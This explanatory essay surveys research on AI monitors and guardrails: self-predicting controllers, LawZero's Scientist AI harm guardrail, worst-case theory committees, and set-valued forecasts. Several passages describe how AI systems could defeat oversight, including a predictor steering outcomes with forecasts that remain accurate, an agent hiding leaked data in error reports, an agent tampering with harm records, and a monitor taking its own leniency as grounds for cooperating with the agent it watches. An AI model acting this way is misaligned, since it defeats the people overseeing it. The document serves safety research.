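Kusum applies these oracles to Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers a vast class of hypotheses and favours the simpler ones. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses, so a hypothesis can refer to the predictor's own forecasts. For example, one hypothesis could set every second digit equal to the one before it and use the predictor's own forecast for the rest. Kusum proves that the predictor learns such partial rules even if no program could generate the remaining digits. An ideal monitor of this type could therefore learn how an agent reacts to a pause without a theory of everything else the agent does.

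Without such an oracle, self-prediction can fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for a variant of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal general-purpose agent. The variant predicts its own actions as well as its observations. But its own behaviour is too complex to be among the hypotheses it considers, so it can never settle on the right one.

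Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build agents that avoid this. Each agent has a single model of a "universe" that contains itself and everything around it, including any other agents predicting it. If the agent initially gives some weight to the true universe, itself included, its predictions converge to the truth. The model must also contain what Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty, meaning that it gives every possible act a nonzero probability. This rules out the 0/0 of the five-and-ten problem.

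These agents learn from their own acts as well as from what they observe. Suppose a controller gives 99 percent probability to a universe in which an AI agent is harmless and the controller lets it run 0.1 percent of the time. It gives the other 1 percent to a universe in which an attacker has corrupted both systems, so that the agent is dangerous and the controller lets it run half the time. If the controller imagines letting the agent run and updates on that act, the probability of the corrupted universe rises from 1 percent to

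0.01 × 0.5/(0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001),

or about 83 percent. If a pause costs 1 and harm costs 10, running the agent seems to cost about 8.3, so the controller pauses it. It may then go on pausing a harmless agent forever, because it never sees what would have happened.

Meulemans and colleagues describe this as a self-fulfilling trap. They prove that for any environment and any set of policies that don't randomise, there are beliefs under which every agent thinks its own policy is best and never sees evidence to the contrary. Convergence to the truth doesn't prevent this, because the agents' beliefs converge only about what happens on the path they follow. Deliberate exploration could get an agent out of the trap, but Meulemans and colleagues warn that random exploration is often unsafe.

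The guarantees also apply to ideal agents, which aren't computable and so can't be built. Agents that predict one another must all use the same oracle, which ensures in advance that their forecasts are consistent. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations, such as neural networks, won't include the true universe among their hypotheses, and they don't yet know how much of the benefit would remain.

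### Treating one's own act as an intervention

The controller in the last example could instead treat its choice as an intervention, meaning a change made from outside the model. It would then estimate what would happen if its output were set to "run", regardless of what usually leads to that output. The choice would not be evidence about attackers, so the probability of corruption would stay at 1 percent. Running the agent would have an expected loss of 0.1, less than the loss from a pause, so the controller would let it run and learn from the result.

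Fallenstein and colleagues' agents compare what their environment would do if their output were replaced by each possible act. In the five-and-ten problem, replacing the output with "take the $10" gives $10, so the agent takes the $10. The agent doesn't need to assign a probability to its own act, so it satisfies even the strong version of Levi's thesis.

A controller that treats its choices as interventions ignores any real information those choices carry. If it might have been corrupted, for example, it should treat an unusual inclination to let a dangerous agent run as a warning sign. It also ignores that copies of itself will probably make the same choice. Suppose two copies of a controller share a pool of human reviewers, and each would miss four harmful actions a week. If one copy claims extra review time, it misses one fewer, but the other misses three more. Claiming reduces a copy's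 own misses whatever the other does, so two copies that treat their choices as interventions both claim, and each misses six. If each copy instead treated its own choice as evidence about the other's, both would leave the pool alone, and each would miss four.

Agents that learn from experience can have the same limitation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a 2021 finding by Bell and colleagues that when an environment reacts to an agent's policy, an agent that learns a value for each act cannot settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable, even if it is the best one available. Leaving the pool alone isn't ratifiable for a single copy, because once it expects both copies to hold back, claiming looks better.

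Meulemans and colleagues think that an agent inside the world it models should treat its acts as evidence. Their practical reason is that today's large predictive models estimate what usually follows an act and don't easily show what an intervention would do. But the cooperation they hope for could be unwelcome in a safety system. If a monitor and the agent it watches were built from the same model, the monitor might take its own leniency as evidence that the agent would cooperate in return.

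A developer can sometimes avoid the dilemma by acting on the system from outside. The developer can change the rule in both copies at once, rather than asking each copy to reason about the other, and count the missed harms, four each under one rule and six under the other. The value of the result depends on how well the test setting matches the real one, and the test wouldn't show how the copies would behave towards an agent that had learned to predict the new rule.

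## Guardrails that block actions by predicted harm

The controllers in the last section forecast outcomes and chose actions in a single program. The Scientist AI, a design from the nonprofit LawZero, separates the two jobs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that only estimates probabilities, and a "scaffold" of separate code that decides what to do with them. The scaffold can use the predictor as a guardrail by blocking any proposed action whose predicted harm is too high. The paper gives requirements and proofs for such a system, but no implementation.

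The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a broad prior and a fixed set of data. Its training data separate facts from claims. If someone writes on a web page that the Earth is flat, the data record that someone wrote it, and the predictor estimates how likely the claim is to be true. Bengio and colleagues hope that the predictor will then explain people's goals and deceptions instead of imitating them.

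### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Suppose an AI agent asks to run a command on a company's live database, and the company has defined harm as losing customer records. The scaffold asks the predictor how likely harm is if the command runs, and how likely it is if the system abstains, so that the agent does nothing. The answers are 0.02 and 0.01. The guardrail converts each to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, and subtracts:

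ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) = −3.892 − (−4.595) ≈ 0.70.

The command therefore roughly doubles the odds of harm. The guardrail blocks a command if the difference reaches a threshold, α, so it would block this one at α = 0.5 and allow it at α = 1. If the command made harm less likely, the difference would count as zero. Bengio and colleagues write the rule for releasing a forecast, which can cause harm when people respond to it. They propose the same kind of check for other actions.

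This comparison avoids the threshold monitor's contradiction because its conditional forecasts of harm, 0.6 if the agent runs and 0.05 if it doesn't, stay correct whether or not the guardrail blocks the agent. Their log-odds differ by 3.35, so the guardrail blocks the agent at any threshold up to 3.35. The condition Boeken and colleagues identified still applies, and an agent that could read the estimates and change its plans would violate it.

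A log-odds difference treats very different increases in risk as equal.

| Risk if the system abstains | Risk if it acts, for a difference of 0.70 | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |

An operator who sets one threshold for everything therefore tolerates much more added harm where the background risk is already high. The opposite problem occurs at very small probabilities, where an increase from one in a million to three in a million is a difference of 1.1 in natural logarithms. Bengio and colleagues' definition of acceptable risk raises any probability below a fixed minimum to that minimum before taking logarithms. But if the minimum were 0.001, an action that raised the risk of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 2,000 would show no difference.

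The rule also considers only how much acting would raise the probability of harm. If an attacker had already made harm 90 percent likely whatever the agent did, acting would not raise that probability, and the guardrail would let the agent continue. Bengio and colleagues assume that abstaining is the cautious option, and say that situations where abstaining is itself risky need separate analysis.

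Small risks can also add up. Suppose α is slightly above 0.1 and an agent runs 50 commands, each of which adds 0.1 to the log-odds of harm. The guardrail allows them all. If the effects add up, the commands together add 5 to the log-odds, raising a 1 percent risk to about 60 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment and suggest that a system could divide it among its actions as a risk budget, but they leave the details to future work. Each comparison also assumes that the guardrail will keep applying its usual rule to later actions, so the predictor has to forecast the guardrail's future decisions too.

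### Keeping the predictor from steering

The predictor's estimates determine whether agents run. An earlier section showed that a forecaster could exploit this kind of influence to improve its score. The Scientist AI has three defences against this.

The predictor treats every released forecast as an intervention, not as evidence. Suppose 10 percent of banks are weak, and a system announces a high risk of failure for 90 percent of weak banks and 5 percent of sound ones. Someone who hears the announcement should raise the probability that the bank is weak from 10 percent to about 67 percent. But when a scaffold only tests a possible announcement, the test gives no new information about the bank, so the predictor should keep the 10 percent and change only its forecast of what depositors would do next.

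The second defence is that no part of training may reward, rank or select a predictor by the consequences of releasing its forecasts, whether real, predicted or desired. Bengio and colleagues call such training "consequence-invariant". This rule excludes reinforcement learning on live outcomes, and also less obvious feedback, such as deploying several versions of the predictor and keeping the one with the smallest errors. Developers can add the results of a deployment to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

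The predictor still has to learn how people react to forecasts. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe training it on questions of the form "if you were to output q, how likely would this event be?", with many values of q. They say that evaluating the answers accurately is an open problem, because at most one forecast is released and the rest have no observed outcomes. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

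The third defence is to have the scaffold make every choice about what to release, using explicit rules that it must follow and people can audit. The guardrail still blocks actions based on their predicted consequences, but the rule it applies is written in code instead of hidden in a neural network.

These rules constrain only the developer. Customers would bring back the selection that the training rules out if they chose among Scientist AIs by score, as in the earlier example of two companies selling monitors.

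### Finding a forecast to release

Some questions are about an event that the answer will affect, so the scaffold needs a forecast that will still be right after its release. If Q is the predictor's estimate, the condition for a forecast q of event y in context x is

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

where "do" marks an intervention. This is the familiar f(p) = p, except that f is now the predictor's estimate of the reaction map. An error in that estimate carries over to the forecast. In the reviewing example, harm occurs with probability 0.3 × (1 − p). If the predictor thought that reviewers were only half as effective, it would solve p = 0.3 × (1 − 0.5p) and report about 26 percent, while harm occurred in about 22 percent of runs.

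During training, the predictor learns what would follow from each possible announcement. There is one answer for each announcement, so the predictor doesn't need to solve this equation. Only the scaffold has to handle cases where the equation has no solution or several.

If the equation has no solution, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release a forecast that approximately minimises the gap between its two sides. Minimising the gap can be a poor guide to safety on its own. For the threshold monitor, which has a threshold of 0.3, the gap is smallest for a forecast just above 0.3. That forecast is about 25 points too high, and it triggers a pause. But if the operator moved the threshold to 0.35, the gap would be smallest for a forecast of exactly 0.35, which lets the agent keep running and cause harm 60 percent of the time. The guardrail could still withhold that forecast, but this would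 help only if the monitor paused agents when it received no forecast.

If there are several solutions, the scaffold may choose among them by any explicit, audited rule. Bengio and colleagues give the example of choosing the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm.

### A predictor that could push a random walk

Bengio and colleagues use a simple game to show what consequence-invariance is meant to prevent. A marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. When the announced forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, the chance of a step to the right in effect equals that forecast. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to announce.

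A predictor could use this freedom to move the marker to position 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever it was to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. All its forecasts would be correct, so nobody who checked them against outcomes would find anything wrong.

Swapping left and right turns each possible history of the game into another that was equally likely beforehand, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give mirrored answers for the two. If it outputs 3/4 at position 3, it must output 1/4 at position −3 and 1/2 at position 0. The steering predictor outputs 3/4 at all three positions, so it is not consequence-invariant.

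This protection doesn't stop an invariant predictor from holding the marker near 0 or driving it away from 0 on both sides, because both patterns are symmetrical. The argument also assumes that, before deployment, all forecasts the system might announce are equally likely. Outside such games, good and bad outcomes are rarely symmetrical. Swapping a bank run and a quiet day, for example, would change much else about the world.

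Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to be invariant, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. An invariant process could still produce a predictor that steers to 5, as long as it was equally likely to produce one that steers to −5, so they need a separate argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

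Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above the limit for the whole deployment, compared with always abstaining. They prove that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group randomly initialised predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were instead a billion, the upper bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

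The proof is short because C and R are defined so that the dangerous share of each group can't exceed C times R. It is harder to show that both are small. For C, Bengio and colleagues argue that the consequences of forecasts are never used in training, so no direct signal favors dangerous predictors. For R, they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, which random predictors rarely make.

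Bengio and colleagues illustrate the second argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each, making 10,000 errors in all. If each error had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all of them would be 10 to the power −20,000. They say this number is only illustrative and their theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's errors may be far from independent. If 1 percent of predictors failed to recognise gradual manipulation, that one weakness could produce all 10,000 errors, and R would be at least 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the relevant errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

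Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Sampling is also hard at the low losses that matter most, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior, the probabilities that perfect reasoning from the prior and the data would give. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the ideal predictor may miss it, and such a miss is not a failure under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. They also exclude harms that a single mistake could cause, which for many agents would include deleting a database. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, hostile queries,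 manipulated training data or several interacting predictors.

They offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal posterior, and the system should become as safe as the ideal predictor would be. This avoids the assumption about C, but it doesn't cover the imperfect predictor a company would deploy.

### Using the most cautious plausible theory

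The Scientist AI's guardrail averages forecasts from different theories of how the world works, weighting each theory by its probability given the data. An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), proposes using the worst forecast from any plausible theory. It compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the most pessimistic member thinks an action is safe enough, so does the member with the correct theory.

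The guardrail decides which theories are plausible by ranking them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is different from the log-odds threshold.) A constructed example shows how much the guardrail depends on α.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Share of the running total | Risk of harm |
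|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 22% | 4% |
| C | 7% | 7.2% | 50% |
| D | 3% | 3% | 20% |

With α = 0.1, only A and B are plausible, so the estimated risk is 4 percent. With α = 0.05, C is also plausible, and the estimate rises to 50 percent. The average over all four theories is 5.6 percent.

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that the true risk stays at or below this worst-case estimate at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The data don't have to be independent, so the result covers an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. But α may have to be tiny. With 1,024 theories that start out equally likely, a 95 percent guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and a guardrail that includes such improbable theories in its estimate will block many actions.

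They tested the method on a simulated slot machine with 1,024 possible settings and ten arms. The agent earned a reward for each pull, but a reward above a certain level made the machine explode, which ended the game. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 games. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few pulls, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

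Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold permitted risks of up to 10 percent per pull. A 10 percent risk on each of 25 pulls gives about a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

The most serious objection is that the guarantee assumes the true theory is among those considered. Suppose that under every theory the guardrail considers, an agent can leak data only through its network connection, but the agent has found a way to hide data in error reports. Every theory then gives a low estimate of the risk from those reports, so even the highest estimate is low. More data would not necessarily help, because it would only show which of the wrong theories fits best.

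In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio also identifies missing hypotheses as the really serious danger. A neural network that gives a hypothesis almost no probability will hardly ever generate it, so checking the hypotheses it generates won't reveal the gap. Bengio proposes searching more widely and including every theory in the scientific literature that fits the data, so that the system would miss only theories that people had missed too. That would help with known hazards, but a highly capable agent might find new ones.

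The 2026 paper makes the same kind of assumption and defends it by allowing theories to be computer programs of any length, which should cover every known scientific model. But a predictor with limited computing power may never consider a theory, even one with a positive prior probability.

The 2024 paper also considers an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records it. As long as the records are correct, no data can distinguish the two, so a guardrail with a small enough α would probably keep both. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail could block the first attempt. But after a successful attempt, the false records would favour the second theory, under which tampering is not harmful.

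### Who chooses among several correct forecasts

Choosing which of several self-consistent forecasts to release requires a criterion other than accuracy. Training that ignores the effects of an oracle's answers doesn't provide one. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* suggests that such training could make an oracle safer if there is only one self-consistent forecast and it is safe, or if one picked at random would probably be safe.

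Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. For the startup founder, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. The rule must do more than require that the probability resulting from an announced set lie in that set. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet that requirement, so someone would still have to choose between them, and the useless answer "anything from 0 to 1" always meets it.

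Heitzig's condition also allows for readers who take only part of the answer seriously. If f(C) is the probability of success after the oracle announces a set C, the condition is

C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C, including none of it}.

The resulting probability is in the set whichever part of the set the founder acts on, and every number in the set results from acting on some part of it. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, even if f has jumps.

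An oracle can build the set step by step. In Heitzig's version of the example, the startup has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, so the oracle adds 0.4 first. Announcing 0.4 would lower the chance to 0.31, so it adds 0.31 too. Announcing 0.31 alone would lead to about 0.23, and announcing both numbers would lead to 0.27. The process continues down towards 0.1 and never reaches 0.8 or 0.9. The smallest set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40.

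Heitzig's alternative is the smallest set that satisfies the condition and also contains every self-consistent single forecast. In the example, it runs from 0.1 to 0.9. It treats all the self-consistent forecasts equally, but the founder learns little from it.

Heitzig also gives a formula for how the founder and her investors react to each possible announcement. They respond to the range of the set, and a wide range moves the chance of success back towards 0.4. The table uses this formula to compare several rules.

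| Rule | Announcement | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Give no answer | none | 40% |
| Say what would happen without an answer | 0.4 | 31% |
| Smallest set | 0.10 to 0.26, and points up to 0.40 | 22% |
| Set with every self-consistent forecast | 0.1 to 0.9 | 41% |
| Self-consistent forecast with the best result | 0.9 | 90% |

Either of Heitzig's rules leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but whoever picks the rule still affects the company's future. In this example, the smallest set nearly halves the founder's chance compared with giving no answer. That result depends on an invented reaction formula, but a company that asked such questions about thousands of startups could do a lot of damage with a rule that looked neutral.

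The smallest set also depends on what would happen if the oracle gave no answer. A simpler version requires the answer to be an interval and assumes that announcing a range never leads to a result outside those that announcing its individual values would produce. If announcing a higher probability also never lowers the result, the answer runs from the no-answer probability to the self-consistent forecast that repeated forecasting would reach from there. In the example, a no-answer probability of 0.79 would give an answer of 0.1 to 0.79, while 0.81 would give 0.81 to 0.9. A small error in estimating the no-answer probability could reverse the message, and an oracle with hidden goals could try to exploit that. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to announcements that the oracle never makes.

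Choosing the forecast with the least predicted harm gives a clearer answer. In the earlier example of a possible bank run, the newspaper's AI would follow this rule by releasing the forecast of 0.1, and the bank would probably survive.

The rule's choice depends on how harm is defined. For the founder, it would pick 0.9 if harm meant the failure of her company, but perhaps not if harm meant investors' losses, because investors would put in more money at 0.9 and one company in ten would still fail. Taking the lowest of several harm estimates also tends to favour estimates that are too low. In addition, the scaffold would be deliberately steering events. Bengio and colleagues accept this as long as people can inspect the rule, but Heitzig wants a rule that does not depend on judging outcomes.

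Fornasiere and colleagues briefly suggest another neutral rule, picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the probability closest to 0.5, the founder's oracle would announce 0.8, the only unstable forecast of the three.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

An oracle could avoid the choice by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. That question has a single answer, and the oracle can't change the outcome it forecasts. Heitzig objects that the premise is false as soon as someone reads the answer. The founder's oracle would forecast 0.4, she and her investors would react, and her chance would fall to 0.31.

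The objection is strong if the founder wants to know how likely her company is to succeed, but weaker if someone is using the forecast to decide whether to step in. If an operator learns that an unmonitored agent has a 60 percent risk of causing harm, they can pause it. The pause makes harm much less likely, but the operator wanted to know the risk without one. They also need a forecast of the risk after a pause, which is why the Scientist AI's guardrail makes two forecasts.

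Heitzig's method also gives an answer for the threshold monitor, where no single forecast comes true. Suppose the monitor pauses the agent if any number in the announced set is above 30 percent. The smallest set is then 5 percent and 60 percent, and announcing it leads to a pause and a 5 percent risk. The set contains the same two numbers as the guardrail's forecasts but doesn't show which action each number belongs to. An operator who saw only the set would know that harm could be likely, but not whether pausing the agent would raise or lower the risk.

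Sets could still help a guardrail when the predictor is unsure how people will react to an action. Heitzig suggests allowing the system to defer a decision as well as act or abstain, and proposes judging actions by the highest risk in the set. A guardrail with a 10 percent limit might allow an action with a risk of 2 to 4 percent, block one with a risk of 20 to 40 percent, and ask a person about one with a risk of 2 to 40 percent.
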